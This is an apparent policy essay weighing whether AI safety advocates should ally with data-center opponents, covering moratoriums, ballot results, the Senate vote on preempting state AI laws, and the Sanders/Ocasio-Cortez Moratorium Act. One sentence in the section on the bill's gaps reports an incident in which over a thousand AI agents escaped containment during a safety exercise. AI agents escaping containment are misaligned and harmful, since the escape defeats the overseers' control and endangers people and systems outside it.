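The delays are short because compute is growing so fast. When it more than doubles every year, the industry makes up a 1% loss in less than a week. Relocation of blocked projects then shortens the delay by another factor of ten or more.

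Narayanan's estimate of a 5 to 10 hour delay implies losing between 0.05% and 0.1% of the world's compute. That might be realistic for a state with few data centers, but it is too low for Texas. SemiAnalysis expects America to add 62 gigawatts in 2028, and Texas's share is close to 30%, or about 18 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis also expects the world to add at least 50 gigawatts in 2027. If Texas lost all 18 gigawatts and nobody replaced them, the loss would be about 16% of those two additions combined, which gives a delay of around ten weeks. The true share would probably be lower, because this total leaves out older capacity and everything other countries add in 2028. If nine tenths of the lost capacity were rebuilt elsewhere, the delay would drop to about six days. Narayanan's figure is therefore a poor guide to the largest states, though even the most favorable assumptions about Texas give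 a delay of only a couple of months.

The formula leaves out several things that could change the answer a lot. It treats the loss as a single event, after which growth continues as before. If opposition permanently slowed growth, the delay would keep getting longer. If the industry grew 2-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, it would need almost four years to grow as much as it otherwise would in three. On the other hand, a one-year pause usually postpones construction instead of preventing it, so AI companies would catch up as the delayed projects opened.

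The formula also assumes that capabilities depend only on compute. Researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips, and a building moratorium wouldn't stop them, though it might leave them with fewer chips for experiments. Companies could also replace old chips with better ones in their existing data centers. And the formula treats all compute alike, but losing only inference compute might not delay the next model at all.

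Finally, some of the blocked data centers might have been a waste of money. MacCarthy and Klaus cite the analyst Paul Kedrosky, who thinks the backlash might save the companies "from themselves". If the industry can support only 100 new data centers but plans 1,000, opponents could block hundreds without depriving anyone of compute they would have used profitably. The companies would end up in better financial shape, which is the opposite of what safety advocates want.

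### How blocking could backfire

Critics argue that even a small delay has drawbacks for safety. They are responding to the view that such a delay may be worth having because safety advocates sacrifice nothing for it.

Some chips would end up outside American law. Asterisk argues that the United States would lose the leverage that comes with having the data centers on its own territory. The US government can inspect a data center in Ohio, or order its owner to switch it off, much more easily than one in Saudi Arabia. Masley is less sure that concentrating data centers in one country is good, because it could also concentrate power. Still, sending the hardware abroad is an awkward first step for anyone who hopes that Congress will eventually regulate advanced AI. This objection is serious for bans that push projects abroad, but it doesn't apply to a ban that moves a project from Tennessee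 to the next state.

Ordinary users could also suffer more than the labs. Masley points out that if companies protect training and ration inference, AI becomes slower, more expensive and less available to the public while the models keep improving. People would then have less firsthand experience of what AI can do just as it became more dangerous. Masley thinks that watching the models improve is the easiest way to start taking the risks seriously. This is plausible, but the public's alarm has grown for many reasons, and people who lose their jobs to AI can notice its effects without using it themselves.

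Outsiders can locate the few campuses used for frontier training because they give off a lot of heat. Masley worries that pressure to scatter compute into smaller buildings, or even into space, would make training runs harder to find. Rules with a size threshold could add to that pressure. New York's 50-megawatt threshold gives developers a reason to build just below it. Masley offers no example of a frontier lab scattering its training for this reason, and a lab that did so would lose some of the convenience of a single site. Still, anyone who wants an enforceable international agreement on AI should want the sites to stay large and few.

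### A national halt, and what to do with the time

Most of these objections concern bans that apply only in some places. Masley accepts that it could be good policy to combine a national moratorium with strict export controls that limit China's ability to catch up. Developers couldn't avoid the moratorium by building in another state, and the export controls would make it harder to send the chips abroad. The Sanders bill includes such controls on exports to countries without comparable AI rules.

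An American halt would also delay dangerous AI by months, rather than the days or hours expected from a ban in a typical state. If all growth in the world's compute stopped for a year, the total would end up 60% lower than it would have been, and the formula gives a delay of exactly one year. An American halt would achieve only part of that delay, and less if companies kept upgrading the chips in existing buildings.

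Such a halt might not last long. Asterisk warns that export controls work in the short run but push countries such as China to make their own chips and use them more efficiently. Purser contrasts data centers with nuclear weapons, which governments have limited partly because the weapons depend on rare materials. Data centers need land, electricity, cooling, fiber and chips, and of these only the most advanced chips are at all easy to control.

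Some safety advocates would therefore rather control the chips directly. David Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal and founded the nonprofit Evitable, wants an indefinite international pause on AI development but thinks a moratorium on data centers isn't enough. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) proposes that manufacturers switch from chips that can train AI to "inference-only" chips. These could only run approved models, so nobody could use stolen or smuggled ones to develop a more capable model. Krueger and 26 colleagues estimate that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips, which would leave little hardware for secret training.

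That figure comes from the people proposing the plan, and much depends on governments agreeing to it. But the proposal shows how much the two camps' aims can differ. It would stop the training that safety advocates fear but leave data centers across the country using water and electricity to run approved models, so a resident of Saline Township would gain nothing. A moratorium on all new data centers would still let a lab train its next model in the ones it already has.

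Supporters of a building moratorium can reply that even a short delay is valuable if governments use it to test models, write rules or negotiate with other countries. That argument depends on how long the delay lasts and who decides how to use it. A determined legislature might pass a law in nine months, but not in ten hours. Purser suggests that Congress use the time to set up an AI safety institute that can require evaluations, and to protect whistleblowers. Congress could do both without stopping any data centers, so a pause would help mainly if AI was moving too fast for those institutions to get ready.

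So far, governments have mostly used the time gained from pauses to address data centers' local effects. Brookings says moratoriums need to produce better data, more transparency, and cooperation among legislators, companies and residents, all of which concern how communities live with data centers. New York officials are using the state's pause to work out how to measure the facilities' electricity and water demands and their effects on their surroundings, according to Scientific American's *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*. This work may well lead to better rules for data centers, but it doesn't require anyone to find out whether the AI models inside them are safe.

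## How opposition becomes political power

Local bans may delay dangerous AI by only hours or weeks, so safety advocates need a better reason to join the people who want them. Supporters of an alliance think opponents of data centers can frighten politicians in a way that safety advocates mostly can't. They consider this influence more important than stopping the buildings, because the same opponents could also demand laws on AI models.

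### Why safety advocates might need allies

Alex McCoy and John Sherman make this case in *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in Transformer. McCoy heads the left coalition at Humans First, and Sherman is president of the AI Risk Network, which tries to explain extinction risk to ordinary people.

McCoy argues that AI safety advocates can't overcome the industry's financial advantage with good arguments alone, and need constituencies that have power of their own. By the spring of 2026, Leading the Future, the network of pro-industry political committees, claimed to have raised $140 million. Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers*. That was a seventh of what Leading the Future claimed. Customers can stop buying from an AI company, workers can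 strike, investors can sell and voters can vote out its political allies, but people who write papers about AI safety can't put comparable pressure on it.

These constituencies mostly care about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. McCoy calls such grievances "symptoms" and thinks safety advocates are fighting the underlying cause, a small group of unaccountable billionaires seeking enormous power. Sherman worries mainly about extinction but says "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He thinks most people need to be convinced that they can do something about superintelligence, not that it is bad.

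McCoy's diagnosis only partly fits what safety advocates fear. It covers the concentration of power well, but not the loss of control over an AI system, which could also happen in a government laboratory with no billionaires involved. A law that made AI companies more accountable to the public wouldn't necessarily make their models safe.

McCoy has a stronger reply to critics such as Anton Leicht, who expect existential risk to drop out of a broad coalition's demands. McCoy says Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and whichever organized groups show up will shape the law. If that is right, unions, parents and environmentalists will still influence the law if safety advocates stay out, but nobody will be asking Congress about loss of control.

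Turnout also supports McCoy and Sherman's argument. In March 2026, Stop the AI Race rallied outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, a city with a long history of protest and a growing dislike of AI companies. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came. One of the movement's demands was that chief executives commit to pausing AI development if everyone else does, which is sensible but hard to turn into a slogan. By comparison, the dispute over data centers drew enough people to fill the firehouse in tiny Murdock, Nebraska.

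Data center meetings happen in hundreds of places, usually in front of an official who lives nearby and can refuse a permit, though a single meeting may not draw a bigger crowd than a safety rally. When safety advocates protest outside Anthropic's office, the company can ignore them.

Opponents of data centers also had local groups in place. *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (2026) reports that the climate group 350 Seattle, the city's Democratic Socialists and others held panel discussions on AI and data centers in the fall of 2025, before anyone had publicly announced a large project in Seattle. The groups expected to help communities elsewhere in the state. By the following June, Seattle was the largest American city with a moratorium. Safety advocates have chapters in some cities, but they lack a comparable network of groups that already know the council members.

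### What the opponents have won

Community opposition stalled or defeated more than $150 billion worth of projects in 2025, according to the research project Data Center Watch. The figure combines delayed and defeated projects, so it is better evidence of opponents' ability to disrupt projects than of their ability to stop them.

The results of November 3, 2026 are easier to interpret. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states. Voters sided against data centers in 40 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) sorts the measures by type. It helps to separate out those that had no legal force.

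| Outcome on November 3 | Binding measures | Advisory measures |
|---|---|---|
| Voters approved a limit on data centers or a statement against them | 25 | 2 |
| Voters rejected a measure favorable to data centers | 6 | 7 |
| Voters rejected a limit | 1 | 0 |

The 25 binding limits include five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Grove City, Ohio, went further than a pause by requiring residents' approval for any development that exceeds set limits on land, water or power, including a power limit of 20 megawatts. Harwood, North Dakota, was the one exception, where voters rejected a review requirement rather than a ban.

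The figure of 40 out of 41 slightly exaggerates the movement's strength, because opponents are most likely to force a vote where they expect to win. But voters also rejected all 13 measures that favored data centers, including four in Wilmington, Ohio, that would have rezoned residential land for them. Six earlier votes in 2026 had the same result.

Whether the issue decided any elections for higher office is less clear. In Ohio, which had 21 of the 41 measures, Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) describes data centers as a central pillar of Brown's campaign. But Democrats also gained a net 262 state legislative seats that week, by Bonatesta's count, so Brown might have won without campaigning on data centers.

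Governors' changes of position are better evidence of political power. In May 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, said a "flat-out moratorium" on data centers wasn't under discussion. The Legislature passed one anyway in June, freezing permits for 12 months. *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium* (Dalban, 2026) reported that it would be the first in the nation if Hochul signed it. In July Hochul instead imposed a milder pause by executive order. By October the pause was a centerpiece of her reelection campaign, according to *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (Campbell, 2026).

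The Legislature's bill is stricter than Hochul's order. It covers projects of 20 megawatts or more, while the order starts at 50, and it would require data centers to produce their own energy, some of it renewable. Hochul's office called the bill complex and said it needed more work. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* that the bill had not yet reached Hochul's desk on December 2, when supporters rallied for it. She has until the end of the year to sign or veto it.

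Hochul attributes her reversal to the scale of 30 pending applications. Politics is a simpler explanation, and it would also account for similar reversals in two other states. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, promoted data centers before freezing approvals for them, and said in August that the companies had "dug their own grave". Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, celebrated a $20 billion Amazon investment in 2025 and signed an order tightening the rules a year later.

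New York had not been a destination for the largest data centers, according to ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026), so its pause also threatened few jobs that people were counting on. In Maine, the legislature's moratorium would have blocked a proposed data center that people were counting on for jobs, in a town that had struggled since its mill closed. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed the statewide bill because of that one project. In November, voters in Maine approved three local moratoriums and a partial ban, which left towns that wanted a data center free to have one.

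Opponents have achieved all this even though few people vote mainly on data centers. In an October poll by Quinnipiac University, 2% of likely New York voters called data centers the most important issue in the governor's race. A politician may still give way on an issue that decides 2% of votes if almost nobody will vote against them for doing so. That is encouraging for safety advocates, whose issue also ranks low, but it means the pressure works best where resistance is weak. Frontier AI companies will resist model regulation much harder than most towns resist losing a data center.

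### The industry's response

AI companies have started spending money to counter the opposition. In *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*, Moore (2026) reported in September that a group backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president said it had $50 million to campaign for data centers, starting in three battleground states.

Later that month OpenAI, SoftBank, the private equity firm Blackstone and its data center operator, QTS, launched the American Infrastructure Alliance with several construction unions. The American Infrastructure Alliance (2026) describes itself as the first nationwide labor and business coalition of its kind. It plans campaigns in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina. Nichols reports that it wants to work with officials on data center standards in 2027 and hopes to head off moratoriums in return.

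Companies don't usually offer to help write rules for themselves unless they expect something worse, so the industry alliance is a good sign that they feel the pressure. Its own polling in Ohio found data centers deeply unpopular until the question included pledges to keep electricity costs low, create jobs and generate tax revenue, so it is likely to make those concessions. That is less encouraging for safety advocates, because none of them would regulate AI models.

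### The 99 to 1 vote

The best test of whether a broad coalition can affect AI law came in 2025, a year before most of the data center victories, when Senator Ted Cruz tried to impose a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Congress had passed no substitute, so the ban would have removed most of the binding rules American AI developers faced, along with any that states were about to write.

Cruz put the ban in a budget bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority but which may contain only budget matters. To make the ban qualify, he tied it to federal grants, so states that regulated AI would risk losing money. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that this backfired. Only $500 million was new money for AI, but opponents warned that states could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband program. That warning gave people with no opinion about AI a reason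 to object.

The moratorium's opponents had little else in common. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* counts 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states among them. The Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals also opposed it, according to CalMatters (2025). The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected that it would stop states from curbing "Big Tech's worst abuses" and undermine their constitutional role (quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*). Civil rights groups worried about automated decisions that deny people health care.

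Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect children, musicians and conservatives. Two days before the vote, she accepted a compromise from Cruz. It shortened the ban to five years and included language meant to protect child safety laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which the country music industry had championed to stop AI from copying artists' voices. Advocacy groups argued that a loophole would gut those protections. Blackburn backed out and joined the Democrats who wanted to remove the ban entirely. Cruz said the deal would otherwise have "passed easily". PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* lists some of those he blamed, including China, the governor of California and a teachers' union leader.

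On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with Cruz in the majority. That margin overstates the opposition to the ban. Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst, said afterward that Republican leaders knew they had lost and wanted a unanimous vote so that nobody would have to take responsibility for the defeat. He called it "a really close win" for opponents of the ban.

The vote count fits Chilson's account. Republicans held 53 Senate seats. One reporter counted three likely Republican votes against the ban after Blackburn changed sides, which would make 50 with all 47 Democrats. A tie would have left the ban in the bill, so the outcome may have depended on one or two more Republicans. Country musicians and parents had an obvious way to persuade those senators, which safety advocates lacked.

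Groups that work on catastrophic risk did a good deal of the organizing. MacKenzie, in *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, writes that ARI helped assemble more than 130 advocacy groups and 260 state legislators against the ban and gather over 25,000 petitions. It also held a press conference for Republican state lawmakers. Encode AI, together with the Young People's Alliance and the children's organizations Common Sense Media and Fairplay, led a letter from more than 140 groups (Encode AI, 2025). These accounts come from the groups themselves. Others organized too, and governors already had their own reason to oppose the ban, since they wanted to keep their powers.

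Whatever safety groups contributed to defeating the ban on state AI regulation, they did it without making their central argument, that AI could cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz, who follows AI policy closely and worries mainly about extinction, found in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* (2025) that people hardly ever mentioned catastrophic risk aloud during the fight, with the "fun exception" of the podcaster Joe Rogan, though such worries probably had some influence in the background. Advocates can be pleased with the result whatever senators' reasons were, because the ban would have stopped states from regulating dangerous models, but no senator promised to do anything about such models.

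The coalition succeeded again later in 2025, when Cruz and Representative Steve Scalise made a second attempt to ban state AI laws. More than 250 organizations, including unions, artists and environmentalists, signed a letter against attaching the ban to a defense bill (Demand Progress, *250+ Orgs to Congress*, 2025). Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits the defeat to a coalition that ranged from the Trump ally Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders and included child-safety groups and AI safety advocates.

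### Passing a law is harder

A musician and a person who fears extinction from AI can oppose the same bill without agreeing on what should replace it. To pass a law, they would have to agree on a text, and each would have to care enough to keep working for it even if the industry offered to satisfy one of them separately. Blackburn's short-lived deal with Cruz was an attempt at such a separate settlement.

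Mowshowitz concludes from this difference that someone opposing a terrible bill can honestly point out every problem with it, including those that aren't their main concern. He thinks honesty requires someone trying to pass a good bill to say why it actually matters, after which they can help other people with their concerns. One reader drew the opposite lesson from the episode, that the way to pass a bill is to fill it with things other people want and build a giant coalition.

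Bills in Congress were more likely to be considered in committee when their supporters represented many different kinds of interests, according to a 2020 article by Geoffrey Lorenz in *The Journal of Politics*. Lorenz studied interest groups' positions on some 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014, and focused on committee consideration because most bills die without it. Having many supporters, or supporters who gave a lot to campaigns, did not have the same association with success. Lorenz's explanation is that committee chairs have limited time and see varied support as a sign that a bill can survive the later stages.

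If the pattern holds for AI, a tenth safety nonprofit would add little to a bill that nine already support, while a nurses' union or an evangelical association could add a lot. The industry's greater wealth would also matter less at this stage than McCoy fears. But the study is observational, so the pattern may have other explanations. Groups may prefer to endorse bills that already look likely to move, or an appealing bill may attract both varied supporters and a committee's attention. Even a bill that a committee considers may never become law.

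The study also measures support for a particular bill, not membership in a broad movement. A farmers' group that opposes a data center in Nebraska does not help a model-testing bill until it endorses that bill. Safety advocates would have to persuade the group to do so, and they have few precedents.

The closest example is the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill. In February 2026 Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known people warning about extinction from AI, at their institute in Berkeley. He also posted a video of experts discussing how AI could kill everyone. In March he announced the bill, which calls for rules on safety and on sharing AI's wealth. It isn't clear how much the meeting influenced the text, since Sanders had been worried about AI for some time. Still, a popular politician took up a demand that Food & Water Watch had justified mainly on energy and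 water grounds, and added a condition about the safety of AI itself. The Philadelphia Inquirer called the bill all but certain to fail.

### Getting a moderate law by threatening a drastic one

A bill can be useful even if it never passes, because the possibility that it might pass puts pressure on its opponents. When Sanders announced the moratorium bill, the White House had just proposed a framework with limited AI regulation and a ban on state rules. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Public First Action and is president of ARI, thought opponents of stricter rules were taking a risk by betting so heavily on that framework: "If they don't get that, plan B is Bernie at the moment."

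The idea is that companies judge a regulation against what they expect to happen without it. In 2024 several leading AI companies fought SB 1047, a fairly mild California bill that would have required safety plans and outside audits for the largest models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The alternative was no law at all, so even a mild one looked burdensome. If the alternative had been a national halt to data center construction, some of the companies might have asked Newsom to sign the bill.

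The threat doesn't have to be very likely. Suppose a moratorium would cost a company 20 times as much as a testing requirement. If accepting the requirement would remove the threat, the company should prefer it as soon as the chance of a moratorium exceeds 1 in 20. Scholars of social movements call this kind of help from a movement's extreme end a positive radical flank effect. (There is a negative kind too, in which the radicals make the moderates look bad.)

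New York provides an example, though only for data centers. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, supports Governor Hochul's pause over the Legislature's bill. Its president, Julie Samuels, called the governor's position "pretty moderate". A technology trade group probably would not have praised a year-long halt to large data centers if a harsher one hadn't been waiting for a signature.

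Safety advocates can't assume the same thing will happen with AI models. The New York companies were choosing between two pauses on buildings, and they preferred the milder one. When the White House became worried about public anger over data centers, it had technology executives commit to paying for the electricity their data centers use. The cheapest way to calm people angry about their bills is to lower those bills. If that works, the threat of a moratorium fades and the companies have no reason to accept rules on training.

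Bargaining also requires someone who can call off the threat. Carson can offer to support a moderate federal law, but cannot make Ohio residents stop voting for bans once it passes. A company that expects the bans to continue gains less by agreeing. Companies can also fight both the moderate law and the drastic one. OpenAI's president and other executives are funding a committee that campaigns against supporters of strict regulation.

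The Sanders bill addresses part of this problem, since lower electricity bills wouldn't end its pause. A moratorium that depends on a water study gives safety advocates no such leverage, however many towns adopt it. An alliance would help them most if they could persuade their allies to demand rules on AI models as a condition for lifting a pause, and to hold out for those rules after the companies offered to fix everything else.

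Carson's warning is awkward for supporters of an alliance, though, because Carson used the threat of Sanders's bill without endorsing it. Opponents of data centers will keep fighting whether or not safety advocates join them, and a safety group can cite their anger when lobbying a senator without allying with them. But if it stays out, it can't influence what they ask for.

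## What happens to the safety demand when it joins a longer list

Safety advocates who join the opponents of data centers can influence the coalition's demands, but so can its other members, so they would have to combine their demand with others about electricity bills, wages and local consent. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's AI Data Center Moratorium Act of March 2026 already combines demands in a similar way, and its text gives a good idea of what each camp gets from a shared bill.

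### Inside the Moratorium Act

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* begins with 16 findings that give Sanders's reasons for the bill. A safety group could have written much of the list. None of the findings mentions water, and only one concerns a data center, Mark Zuckerberg's project in Louisiana, which will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. Six are predictions or plans for AI to replace workers. Sanders also quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes us out, along with calls for regulation or a slowdown from the heads of leading AI companies.

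Sanders's bill defines an AI data center broadly. The definition covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a term the bill leaves undefined. It also covers any site that exceeds 20 megawatts and either can deliver 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses liquid cooling. It does not distinguish between training and inference.

The halt is much stricter than local moratoriums. Construction could not "commence or proceed", so developers would have to stop projects already under way. They also couldn't upgrade existing data centers. Upgrading probably includes installing newer chips, in which case AI companies would lose the easiest way to add compute without new buildings. While it lasted, the halt would limit training more than any town or state could.

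It would end only when Congress passed one or more laws that met all the conditions below and expressly lifted it.

| What the new laws must ensure | Connection to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|
| The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release | Direct |
| Policies prevent AI from displacing workers | Indirect, if they slow the adoption of AI |
| The public shares the wealth AI companies generate | Indirect, if sharing it limits the concentration of power |
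| New data centers don't raise consumers' utility bills | None |
| They don't worsen climate change or harm the environment | None |
| Affected communities can approve or reject them | None, apart from possible delay |
| They receive no government subsidies | None, apart from higher costs |
| They create union jobs with strong labor standards | None |

Only the approval requirement deals directly with what safety advocates fear, and even it lists "the future of humanity" alongside working families' well-being, privacy and civil rights. It also has a large gap because it covers products before release, so a lab could train a dangerous model and use it internally without approval. Nor would it cover what happens during testing. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident that summer in which over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during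 a safety exercise and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was hacked.

The reporting rules favor the other camp even more. Every quarter, the Secretary of Energy would have to publish eleven kinds of information about each data center, including its water use, cooling chemicals, noise levels and wages. The Secretary could issue subpoenas and inspect sites to check the information. But the list doesn't include how many chips a data center contains or what models a company is training there.

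The bill's export controls on AI hardware apply to any country without comparable laws, and "comparable" refers to the whole list of conditions. Taken literally, the bill would require Britain or Japan to adopt American-style rules on union labor and community consent before it could buy chips for AI data centers. Probably no country would qualify when the bill took effect.

The bill makes every condition compulsory, but no Congress can bind a later one. Lawmakers with enough votes could end the halt after meeting only the conditions they cared about. The approval requirement would survive only if enough of them refused to lift the halt without it, and most of the people pressing them to keep the halt would have other priorities.

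The bill hasn't come close to that stage. According to its official print (U.S. Senate, 2026), it went to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, had spent much of the previous year trying to block state AI laws.

### One tool for many problems

Nat Purser thinks Sanders's fear of AI is sincere but that the bill is a poor way to act on it. In Asterisk, she calls it a "progressive policy grab bag" and argues that tackling safety, jobs and utility costs in one unwieldy bill makes progress on any of them less likely. Someone who wants the government to test AI models but opposes mandatory union labor would have to vote against both.

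Purser also objects that the definition would catch ordinary cloud computing. AI made up only about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025, and many sites that do other work meet the bill's power and cooling thresholds. On exports, she argues that the United States has a narrow and shrinking lead in advanced chips, which it could use to negotiate international safety rules. She considers it a waste to use that lead to spread American labor and environmental priorities instead.

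Purser is less convincing when she infers the bill's real purpose from the order of Sanders's arguments. In the statement she cites, Sanders starts with the environment and electricity, then turns to jobs and finally AI safety, so she concludes that the bill is mostly about opposing local construction. But the March press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), lists safe AI first among the bill's aims and electricity prices last. The eleven reporting requirements are better evidence for Purser's view, because they show which concerns the drafters worked out in detail.

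A reader replied to Purser that a bill with no chance of passing can still help build a coalition. People who joined because they worried about the environment or their jobs might listen to a warning about AI's wider dangers, since Sanders takes their concerns seriously. The reader compared this to the YIMBY movement for more housing, which includes developers, libertarians, young renters and some socialists, many of whom can't stand each other. The reader suggested that a later version of the bill could then include more of Purser's ideas.

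This is a fair defense of a bill meant to send a message, and Purser herself says the indirect effects of such bills are the ones that matter. But the comparison with housing makes the Moratorium Act look better than it is. YIMBYs have many reasons for wanting more homes, and each new home serves all of those reasons. Sanders's coalition agrees on a halt but has at least eight ideas about what should end it.

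Each side also has to learn about the other's concerns. If safety advocates learn about electricity rates while their new allies learn nothing about loss of control, the coalition will grow without increasing support for the safety demand.

### How a movement drifts

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Anton Leicht argues that the safety demand would lose ground even in a movement that safety advocates started themselves. He says people join a movement because they share a rough idea and some specific demands, and they judge its success by whether it wins those demands. Changing the demands later feels like betrayal and often splits the group.

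AI safety advocates need to change their demands often because the facts that determine which policies would help keep changing. These include how good Chinese models are, how companies divide compute between training and inference, and which stages of training produce the most dangerous abilities. A movement that had organized around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a legal threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations for training a model, would now have an unworkable demand. The Moratorium Act's findings, for example, cite a 2023 open letter asking labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, a level they passed long ago.

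A small group of experts can quickly drop an outdated policy. A mass movement could too, if its members could see that the policy no longer worked. Leicht gives the example of road safety, where campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths. Nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction that way, and some apparent victories may even make things worse. For example, a lab might respond to pressure by keeping a powerful model for internal use, which the approval requirement in Sanders's bill could encourage.

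A blocked data center is an obvious win because members can drive past the empty field. If people judge their movement by results they can see, a coalition that wants both to make AI safer and to block data centers will tend to put its effort into the data centers, without anyone deciding to abandon safety.

Leicht expects this drift to end in movement capture, in which causes other than the founding one take over a movement's agenda. Anger at corporations, worry about the environment and demands for equality are all close to AI safety and easier to explain. When leaders struggle to tell members what to do about superintelligence, the movement turns to these causes instead, especially before a populist presidential election.

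Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the safety message to succeed, support part of this account. They found that campaigns about extinction had not produced sustained mobilization, while concern about AI rose when messages dealt with jobs, relationships or mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see how extinction relates to their own lives. An organizer who uses these messages will recruit more people, but most of them will have joined because of jobs or relationships.

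Capture is a slightly odd description of an alliance over data centers, though, because safety advocates didn't found that movement and can't have it taken from them. They run the smaller risk of spending their staff and money on another movement's goals. Humans in Control, which no longer talks only about catastrophe, fits Leicht's warning better. Its wider message could be a sensible way to meet people or the start of drift, and it's too early to tell which.

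Leicht also thought that safety advocates lacked a goal as simple and large as Brexit, which united people with very different motives. A ban on superintelligence is now such a goal. It doesn't go out of date when training methods change, though the legal definition of superintelligence might. But a coalition like this may not last after it wins. The voters who backed leaving the EU didn't unite behind another cause afterward, and safety advocates would still need support for enforcing a ban years after Congress passed it.

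### Whether one AI bill is enough

Even if allies never change what safety advocates ask for, politicians might satisfy the public with something else. Masley imagines two candidates, one who wants heavy regulation of AI companies to prevent catastrophe and one who wants to ban data centers. Voters would probably think the second was tougher on AI. Masley even worries that regulating models is starting to look like the option friendlier to big technology companies.

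A politician who backs a moratorium gets credit for doing something about AI. Anyone who then proposes model regulation is asking for a second AI bill, and voters who don't follow the subject closely may wonder why they need one. Leicht similarly worries that many policies respond to the public's wish for AI regulation without making AI safer.

Masley says he is unsure about this argument. The public could get both kinds of law, and politicians' behavior in 2026 gives some reason to expect it. Besides backing a moratorium, Sanders introduced a bill in June to tax the stock of the largest AI companies and put the proceeds in a public wealth fund, and in September he proposed a ban on superintelligence. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that possible presidential candidates were also hurrying to release AI plans. California's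 governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies. None of them seemed to think the fight over data centers had exhausted voters' interest in AI.

But Sanders and presidential hopefuls are the politicians least likely to stop at one bill. Masley's worry applies more to someone like Amy Acton in Ohio, whose conditions for data centers don't cover AI models. Even those conditions don't prove that data center rules are replacing model regulation, because a governor controls permits but has much less authority over how a lab in California trains its models. Better evidence would be whether lawmakers who voted for moratoriums vote differently on model regulation from similar lawmakers who never had the chance to vote on a moratorium, but most of the votes on model regulation haven't happened yet.

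Even if Masley is right, staying out of the alliance wouldn't stop politicians from taking the credit. Safety advocates inside the coalition could at least say publicly that a building ban doesn't count as AI regulation, although their allies may not like it.

### When partners use the same words

Some safety advocates worry about "conflationary alliances", in which partners unite around a word that each understands differently. The ambiguity helps at first because everyone can support the slogan, but it becomes a problem when somebody has to turn the slogan into a law.

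Ocasio-Cortez provided an example when she announced the Moratorium Act. She listed government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and higher electric bills, then called for a halt until Congress could address the "existential harm AI poses to our society". A safety advocate would take "existential harm" to mean extinction or permanent loss of control. The harms she listed are serious, but a law could deal with all of them without making human extinction any less likely.

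"Safe" has the same problem. The bill would require AI products to be "safe and effective", a phrase familiar from drug regulation. To a parent, a safe chatbot is one that doesn't encourage a child to self-harm. To a civil rights group, it might be one that doesn't discriminate, and to a safety researcher, one that won't resist being switched off. "Pause" can mean pausing construction or pausing a training run. Two groups could campaign together for a year to "Pause AI" before discovering that one would accept clean power and the other wants to stop the next model.

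How much this matters depends on what safety advocates need from their allies. If they already had an effective and politically feasible policy, they would mainly need votes, and people can vote for the same bill for different reasons. But some advocates think an effective policy would have to be far more drastic, such as strict limits on how many AI chips a private individual may own, or an international pause negotiated with China. They doubt that politicians or voters would accept such measures without a fairly accurate picture of the danger. A coalition built on vague language would bring in supporters who lack that understanding and might desert as soon as they saw the actual proposal.

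This is a good argument against relying on slogans for the most drastic policies. It is weaker against a coalition for testing requirements or whistleblower protection, which people can support without believing that superintelligence is near. Partners can also put specific demands in writing. A joint demand for pre-training review of frontier models is much clearer than a demand for safe AI, and if a group won't sign it, its partners learn where they disagree.

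### Whether worries crowd each other out

Much of this dispute assumes that attention to one AI problem takes attention away from another. Critics of the extinction story have long made the reverse claim, that talk of doomsday distracts people from bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

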